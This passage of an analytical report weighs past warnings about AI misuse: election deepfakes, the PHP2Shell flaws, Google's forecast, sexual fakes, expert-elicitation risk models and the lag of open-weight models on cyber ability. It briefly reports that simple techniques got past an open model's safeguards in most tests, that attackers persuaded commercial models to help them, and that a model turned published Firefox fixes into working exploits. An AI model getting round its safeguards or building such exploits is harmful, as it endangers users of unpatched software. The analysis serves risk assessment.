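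Some protections had weakened since then. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that no federal rule restricted AI in political messages and that Meta and X had dropped professional fact-checking. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that researchers at the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, had found serious gaps in chatbots' safeguards. Most of the chatbots they tested could not recognise AI-generated media, even media the chatbots had made themselves. Other protections had grown. At least 29 states now had laws on AI in campaign advertising, and AI companies had set up election "war rooms" (Newton, 2026, *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*).

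This time campaigns used AI openly and on a large scale. By mid-October they had spent more than $137 million on AI-generated advertisements, most of it on the Republican side (Walker, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, 2026). Republicans told Axios that such advertisements were cheaper and easier to make (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). PolitiFact described six advertisements that one group released against James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, including one in which a lifelike AI version of him calls Jesus "a radical feminist".

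Talarico won. The advertisements did not sway voters, according to Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, and Republicans lost heavily across the country. These results make a large effect less likely, but they cannot rule out a small one. The fakes could have taken one point from Talarico without changing the result, because he won by more than that. Republicans may also have lost for reasons unrelated to their advertising.

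Researchers at Utah Valley University found in a laboratory study that deepfakes could sway opinion as effectively as real media, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. This result is compatible with deepfakes changing few votes in elections, if genuine campaign videos also change few.

The 2026 midterms weaken the argument that safeguards alone prevented a disaster in 2024, because AI was far more common by then and still had no obvious effect on the results. But the comparison is imperfect because so much else had changed, and researchers had had only a few weeks to study the midterms. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, write that fundamental questions about how effective the technology is remain open.

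The warning that voters would begin to doubt real footage is harder to dismiss. Experts quoted in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) worried about this, and there were already examples in 2024, such as Donald Trump's false claim that a crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated. Election results cannot show how common such doubt has become.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

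PHP is a programming language that runs some 70% of websites. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) explains that researchers found several worrying flaws in it in 2024, which stayed unrepaired because nobody could exploit them. That decision implicitly assumed that the flaws would remain unexploitable, but in 2026 a team called Calif used AI to help build working attacks. Calif warned the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and large web hosts received repairs before the public release on 21 October.

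The press called the two flaws PHP2Shell, and many specialists expected a wave of break-ins. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit them to 17 October, four days before the public patch. By 22 October Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Banks in Japan still went offline.

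SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that, as of 26 October, one network of decoy servers had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws, from over 600 addresses. Attackers had succeeded 35 times against decoys that another researcher had set up to favour them. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm it. Denis Calderone, a security specialist, warned against confusing a large number of attempts, an attack that works on one server, and mass exploitation.

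The absence of mass break-ins in October is only weak evidence that the alarm was exaggerated, because the emergency repairs made a quiet month likely even if the alarm was justified. Suppose the chance of mass break-ins was 40% without the repairs and 5% with them, while a critic thinks it was never more than 2%. A quiet October was then 95% likely if the alarm was justified and at least 98% likely if the critic was right.

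The unrepaired servers are a better test, because many ran outdated versions of PHP and still gave attackers plenty of targets. Repairs alone therefore cannot explain why so few attacks worked, and the flaws were evidently also hard to exploit. Whittaker, who admits expecting a wave of break-ins, credits the secrecy before the release, the difficulty of the attack and luck.

The danger had not passed by the end of October. Another security company had privately built an attack that its chief executive described as reliable on standard servers. In late November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had reopened the route. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria", which suggests that attackers had not taken over a large share of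 the web by then.

Attackers can exploit other flaws much sooner. In July 2026 a security company disclosed one in WordPress, the popular website software. Attack tools appeared in public within hours and scanning for vulnerable sites began immediately, according to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress*. An attacker with one of these tools did not need to solve the technical problem that protected many PHP servers.

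### Google's forecast for 2026

Google published its *Cybersecurity Forecast 2026* on 4 November 2025. In *Preparing for Threats to Come*, Greenberg (2025) writes that the forecast contains no "crystal ball" predictions and builds on trends Google's specialists were already seeing.

Google's main forecast was that attackers' use of AI would shift from the exception to the norm. This came true within a year if Google's John Hultquist is right that all attackers now use AI in some capacity. But that is Google's assessment of its own forecast, which set no threshold for "the norm". The Cambridge study of criminal forums found that many beginners got little from AI, which suggests that the forecast was only partly borne out.

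Google also expected a "significant rise" in prompt-injection attacks on companies' AI systems. There is no count for 2025, so nobody can confirm a rise in 2026. Even a rough check of the forecast that criminals would commit more fraud with cloned voices has to wait until the FBI publishes its figures for 2026.

Another forecast was that ransomware and data-theft extortion would remain the most financially disruptive type of cybercrime. Whether it was right depends on which losses are counted. Victims reported more than $8 billion in investment fraud losses to the FBI in 2025, but the FBI's ransomware figures normally leave out the cost of lost business and repairs.

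Greenberg's summary does not mention AI finding and exploiting unknown flaws, the development that caused the most alarm in 2026. It discusses agents mainly as software that companies will use and have to manage, although Anthropic reported an agent-run espionage campaign that same month. Google made safe predictions by extending current trends, but this method is likely to miss a sudden jump in ability.

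A more testable forecast would have been that at least a third of the break-ins Mandiant investigated over the next 12 months would show signs of AI use. Mandiant could then have published the actual share, whether or not it reached a third.

### Sexual images of private people

People were already using AI to make pornographic fakes before the 2018 scenarios were published. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who posted pornographic face swaps in late 2017, yet the scenarios include no sexual images of private people. Brundage and colleagues described fakes of state leaders, and the warnings of 2024 were mostly about candidates. Meanwhile, people used AI to make sexual images of schoolgirls, and in early 2026 Grok's users publicly generated such images of women and children.

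Forecasters may have overlooked fake sexual images because they thought of fakes as a way to deceive. A fake sexual image can humiliate its subject even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, whereas a fake of a candidate has to convince voters. The image can do this harm even if it circulates only within one school, and making one takes little skill or money.

### Cost, skill, profit and defence

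How much AI saved over older methods is a better guide to which warnings came true than how little it cost. The Biden recording cost only $1, but deceptive election material was already cheap, so AI saved little. Tailoring phishing emails by hand is slow, as Heiding and colleagues found, so automation saved fraudsters a lot of time.

Skill matters most when an attack has steps that software cannot perform. Someone with a list of toxic molecules still has to make one, and someone planning an assassination by robot has to obtain explosives and get the robot into a ministry. By contrast, a fraudster with a cloned voice needs only a telephone and a way to receive the money.

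Fraud also brings in money immediately, which gives criminals a reason to keep improving a method that works one time in a hundred. A propagandist may never learn whether a fake changed any votes. Profit does not explain every case, since GTG-1002 was after information and many people who make sexual images want to humiliate someone.

Defenders do best when a few organisations can protect many people at once. The PHP Foundation could send one patch to the largest web hosts, and US regulators could ban a type of call. No similar patch can be sent to every family that might receive a call using a cloned voice.

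These explanations fit the cases partly because the outcomes were already known. A fair test would require a complete list of warnings, including the many now forgotten, each recorded in advance with a probability. If a forecaster gives 20 independent warnings a 10% chance each, about two should come true, and there is a 12% chance that none will. A single failed warning, or a single spectacular success, is therefore very weak evidence about the forecaster.

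## From a demonstration to an estimate of threat

Cost, skill, profit and defence help to explain past cases, but an analyst judging a new demonstration has to work forwards, from the laboratory to a victim's loss. A demonstrated attack causes harm only if all of the following are true:

1. The attack works in the laboratory.
2. It works on real targets.
3. The people who want to carry it out are able to.
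4. It serves them better than their present methods.
5. They adopt it.
6. It gets past defences.
7. It causes a loss.

Most demonstrations provide evidence about only one or two of these. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe one that goes further than most. With the research group Epoch AI, they tested GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had published fixes for some security flaws but had not yet delivered them to users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each.

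The attack therefore worked in the laboratory and on real software with about 200 million users. A small gang could afford it but might lack the researchers' skill in setting up the model. The experiment provides much less evidence about the rest of the list. A criminal who already gets in with stolen passwords may see no reason to change, and this kind of attack stops working once users receive the update. The experiment also can't show how many victims would lose anything.

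The items on the list affect the threat in different ways. Whether people can use an attack, prefer it and adopt it determines how many attempts they make. The weaknesses and defences of real targets determine how many attempts succeed. A rough estimate of the harm is then:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

A success rate from a laboratory helps to estimate only one of these four factors.

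### A worked example

Suppose a new attack method succeeds in 60% of laboratory tests, but only 20% of real targets have the weakness it exploits, and existing defences let through 30% of attempts. The chance that a real attempt succeeds is then 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3.6%. If the old method succeeds 3% of the time, the new one is only slightly better in practice.

If attackers make 1,000 attempts with each method, the new one raises successes from 30 to 36. But if the new method is so cheap that they make 5,000 attempts, successes rise to 180. Of the 150 extra successes, 6 come from the higher success rate and 144 from the 4,000 additional attempts.

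That division slightly overstates the effect of volume, because some of the 144 successes depend on both changes. At the old rate of 3%, the additional attempts would have produced 120 successes. Volume therefore accounts for at least 120 of the extra 150, or 80%, however one divides the 24 that depend on both changes. Raising the laboratory success rate from 60% to 90% without additional attempts would produce only 54 successes in all.

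When attempts become cheaper, losses may grow more slowly than the number of successful attacks. Suppose a gang's successes rise from 30 to 180. If someone has to move the stolen money by hand, and the gang has enough people for only 60 thefts, the other 120 successes earn it nothing. Attackers may also turn to smaller victims once an attempt costs almost nothing. If the gang could collect from all 180 victims but the average loss fell from $10,000 to $2,000, total losses would rise by only 20%, from $300,000 to $360,000, with six times as many victims.

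### Correlated steps and changing defences

Multiplying the three percentages gives the right answer only if 30% is the pass rate at targets that have the weakness. If it is an average over all targets, the result may be badly wrong, because the same average is compatible with very different pass rates at susceptible firms. Firms that run old software may also have poor defences, in which case the rate might be 60%. Or the weakness may occur mostly in specialised software at large firms with good security teams, where the rate might be 15%.

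| Assumption | Chance of success | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 3% | 1,000 | 30 |
| New method, same number of attempts | 3.6% | 1,000 | 36 |
| New method, more attempts | 3.6% | 5,000 | 180 |
| Susceptible targets have weaker defences | 7.2% | 5,000 | 360 |
| Susceptible targets have stronger defences | 1.8% | 5,000 | 90 |
| Defenders adapt after 1,000 attempts | 1.2% on average | 5,000 | 60 |

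In the last row, defenders learn to recognise the attack, and the pass rate falls from 30% to 5% after the first 1,000 attempts. Those attempts produce 36 successes, and the other 4,000 produce only 24. If the pass rate had fallen to 5% before the attacks began, all 5,000 attempts would have produced 30 successes, the same as the old method. More attempts may speed up this learning by giving defenders more examples.

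Targets can also be correlated. For example, they might all rely on the same email filter, which has a 30% chance of missing the attack everywhere and a 70% chance of stopping it everywhere. The average is still 180 successes, but the actual result will be either about 600 or none. An insurer or a government would treat that very differently from a steady 180.

### Models built on expert estimates

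*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the research organisation SaferAI, applies the same four factors to nine kinds of attack. These range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, using crime data and case studies, and had a specialist review the results. They then estimated how AI would change each factor.

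The researchers ranked tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks by difficulty, then asked specialists what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Of the 43 specialists they approached, nine took part. For one scenario, ransomware against small firms, each specialist had to make 50 judgements, giving a best guess and a plausible range for each. The specialists then discussed and revised their answers. This took so much expert time that, for the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different specialists.

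The method accounts for some of the correlation between steps. Specialists estimated the chance of completing each step, assuming the attacker had completed the one before. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance of completing the whole attack, as long as completing one step means that the attacker has completed all the earlier ones. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the specialists' ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly losses. Each draw used only one specialist's values to avoid mixing one person's pessimism with another's optimism.

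The AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios but appeared to lower them in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The researchers give two reasons for the apparent fall. The simulated specialists thought AI tools might mislead or slow down capable attackers, and they tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI. Such ranges can leave out the few enormous losses that greatly raise an average, which lowers the average even if attackers are no less dangerous. The apparent fall is therefore poor evidence that AI protects large firms.

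Human and simulated specialists could be compared only on ransomware against small firms. Their estimates of probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied, so three estimates that are each 70% lower give a product that is 2.7% of the original (0.3³ = 0.027). In some comparisons, the human specialists expected AI to add more than ten times as much risk as the simulated ones did.

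The nine people also disagreed with one another, mostly about quantities, and more so as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The estimates are therefore least certain for future models, which governments and companies most need to plan for.

To simplify, the researchers assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not respond to it. Both assumptions probably make the estimates too high, as the last row of the table suggests for defenders. On the other hand, they did not model extreme losses separately, and they acknowledge that people find these hard to estimate by intuition. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The estimates are more useful for identifying which factor two specialists disagree about.

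*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends using expert judgement on the grounds that many AI risks have no precedent. It points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert estimates for power plants. The comparison is helpful but incomplete because an attacker, unlike a failing pump, looks for a way round a new defence.

The same study explains why one difficult step can matter more than all the others. If an attack has four steps that each succeed 90% of the time and a fifth that succeeds 5% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3.3% of the time. A model that makes the four easy steps certain to succeed raises the overall rate only to 5%, while one that raises the hard step's success rate to 50% raises the overall rate to about 33%. An average score across the five skills could hide this difference.

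These models work best for crimes that already happen, because they multiply their factors instead of adding them as Anthropic's risk score does. If no amateurs now attack a certain kind of industrial plant, there is no existing number of attackers to multiply by AI's effect. Specialists have to guess, without past cases, how many there would be.

### The marginal risk of publishing a model

Much of the argument about access concerns open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the models.

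*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* sets out a six-step framework that compares the risk after an open model is published with the risk from existing tools or from closed models, which people can use only through the developer. In early 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and their colleagues applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons. Six of the seven left out at least part of the analysis, so they could not by themselves show that open models had added risk.

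The researchers also assessed the marginal risk in two cases. They judged it to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, no criminals were known to have succeeded with an open model, and defenders could run the same searches on their own software. They judged it to be considerable for sexual images of people who had not consented. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open models let non-experts make them of a particular person. Because the models could run on a phone or laptop, keeping them out of circulation was not feasible. It was more practical to restrict specially adapted models and the distribution of the images.

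The judgement about software flaws has held up less well, as later models found thousands of them. But the researchers had stated their assumptions, including that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. A reader in 2026 can therefore see which part of the argument to check, which would be much harder if the researchers had published only the word "low".

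The framework also helps to distinguish new kinds of attack from increases in familiar ones. An increase alone can cause a defence to fail. For example, people could use AI to generate more child sexual abuse images than police can investigate.

The framework's designers acknowledge that it covers only known kinds of misuse and does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of publication. Open models, for example, let people keep sensitive data on their own computers and let researchers study a model that its developer cannot change or withdraw. An analyst could correctly find some marginal risk and still conclude that a developer should publish the model.

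### A lag of six to seven months

Closed models have generally been the most capable, so the time an open model takes to catch up is a rough measure of how long an ability stays under a developer's control. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this estimate to 16 October 2026 and also lists a lag of four months across all abilities, published in May.

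Other estimates differ somewhat. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that an earlier version, GLM-5.2, was four months behind the frontier on short tasks that test a single skill and nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used fewer tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

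Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, suggest a shorter gap. They say that models with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview had arrived five months after its announcement in April. Epoch AI's estimate is less alarming. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release in August would put it level with the closed models of about January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in emphasising the danger of its rival's model. On either estimate, though, the delay is a matter of months.

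AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Someone still has to repair each flaw and deliver the repair to every user. The Firefox experiment shows how an attacker with an open model could use the time between a repair's publication and its delivery.

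The risk an open model adds also depends on how well closed models resist misuse. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests and never got past those of the Claude models they tested. Cisco Talos, however, found real attackers who had persuaded commercial models to help them. If determined criminals can already misuse a closed model, publishing an equally capable open one helps them less than Anthropic's comparison implies, though it still removes the chance that a company will notice them and close their accounts.

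Open models can also be much cheaper, which lets attackers make more attempts. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $12.50 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. DeepSeek's model did less well on the simulated company attack, so the saving would not apply to every task an attacker might attempt.

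The lag does not predict when attacks will begin, because criminals may take months to learn to use a model or may prefer older methods. AISI also warns that its measurements do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large advances that closed models made in April 2026.

### Evidence of use or evidence of capability

People who see the same demonstration can disagree about when to act on it. Some want evidence that criminals are using the attack before a government or company restricts a model. An attack that works in the laboratory could still fail at any step before it causes a loss, and several past warnings have not come true. Restrictions also hinder defenders, since the models that help attackers find flaws help defenders find them too.

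According to Epoch AI, sceptics responded to Mythos Preview by pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on a range of cyber tests and had launched without a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence against a rare one. Both models were also closed, so their developers could limit access and watch for misuse.

Others argue for acting once a model can do serious harm, because the first clear evidence of misuse might be the catastrophe itself. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Many companies' safety frameworks already take this approach by calling for extra safeguards when a model reaches a set level of ability. Governments sometimes take it too. Axios' *China's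 AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, expected AI to accelerate cyber threats dramatically within months.

Waiting also has a drawback when models improve quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the newest models at the end of a year-long study could complete tasks nearly six times as long as the models in the study could. The estimate is based on tests rather than real-world damage, so it does not mean that the threat grew sixfold.

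Whether to wait for evidence of real use before restricting a tool depends on how often the harm occurs and how large it is. Suppose police record 1,000 cases of a certain fraud every month, and a new AI tool raises the number by 20%. Monthly counts would usually vary by only about 30 in either direction by chance, so a rise of 200 would be visible within a month if people's reporting habits stayed the same. Waiting for that evidence would allow 200 additional frauds, after which the company could restrict the tool. In this case, it makes sense to wait if many honest people need the tool.

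That standard is unreasonable for a disaster that happens once in a century. If AI raised the yearly chance from 1% to 2%, a decade without a disaster would still be 82% likely, compared with 90% if the risk had not changed. Ruling out a yearly chance of 2% with 95% confidence would take nearly 150 years without a disaster. For rare, very large harms, such as a biological attack that kills thousands of people, governments and developers therefore have to act on capability and other indirect evidence. Uplift trials and failed attempts may give some warning, but nobody can count on smaller attacks to reveal the danger first.

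An uncertain threat does not justify every precaution. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, raising its yearly chance by one percentage point adds $1 billion a year in expected losses. If officials think there is a one-in-ten chance that AI has raised the risk that much, the added expected loss falls to $100 million a year. A safeguard that removed the added risk for $20 million a year would be well worth the money, while one that cost $5 billion would be hard to defend on these figures. Some people would pay more to avoid an irreversible loss. The main dispute is usually over the one-in-ten estimate, which comes from expert judgement rather than counts of past events.

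A harm that fits the "frequent and small" pattern can still be serious for the victim. A fake sexual image, for example, can do lasting damage to the person it shows. Such images are common enough that there has long been sufficient evidence of real use, so the need for that evidence is no longer a reason to delay.

Cyberattacks fall into both groups. Most are frequent and separate, and the public can learn from them without a catastrophe. A flaw in software that runs much of the web is more like the shared email filter in the worked example, because one successful method could affect very many targets at once. If defenders waited for evidence of mass break-ins before preparing, they would be unprepared for the first ones. It is therefore reasonable to act on evidence of capability for this kind of flaw, even though ordinary phishing calls for evidence of use.

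A temporary restriction is often a good compromise. Anthropic, for example, could widen access to Mythos Preview if the danger proved smaller than feared. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and tested and strengthened its controls in the meantime. Once the weights were public, Z.ai could not take them back even if the danger proved greater than expected.
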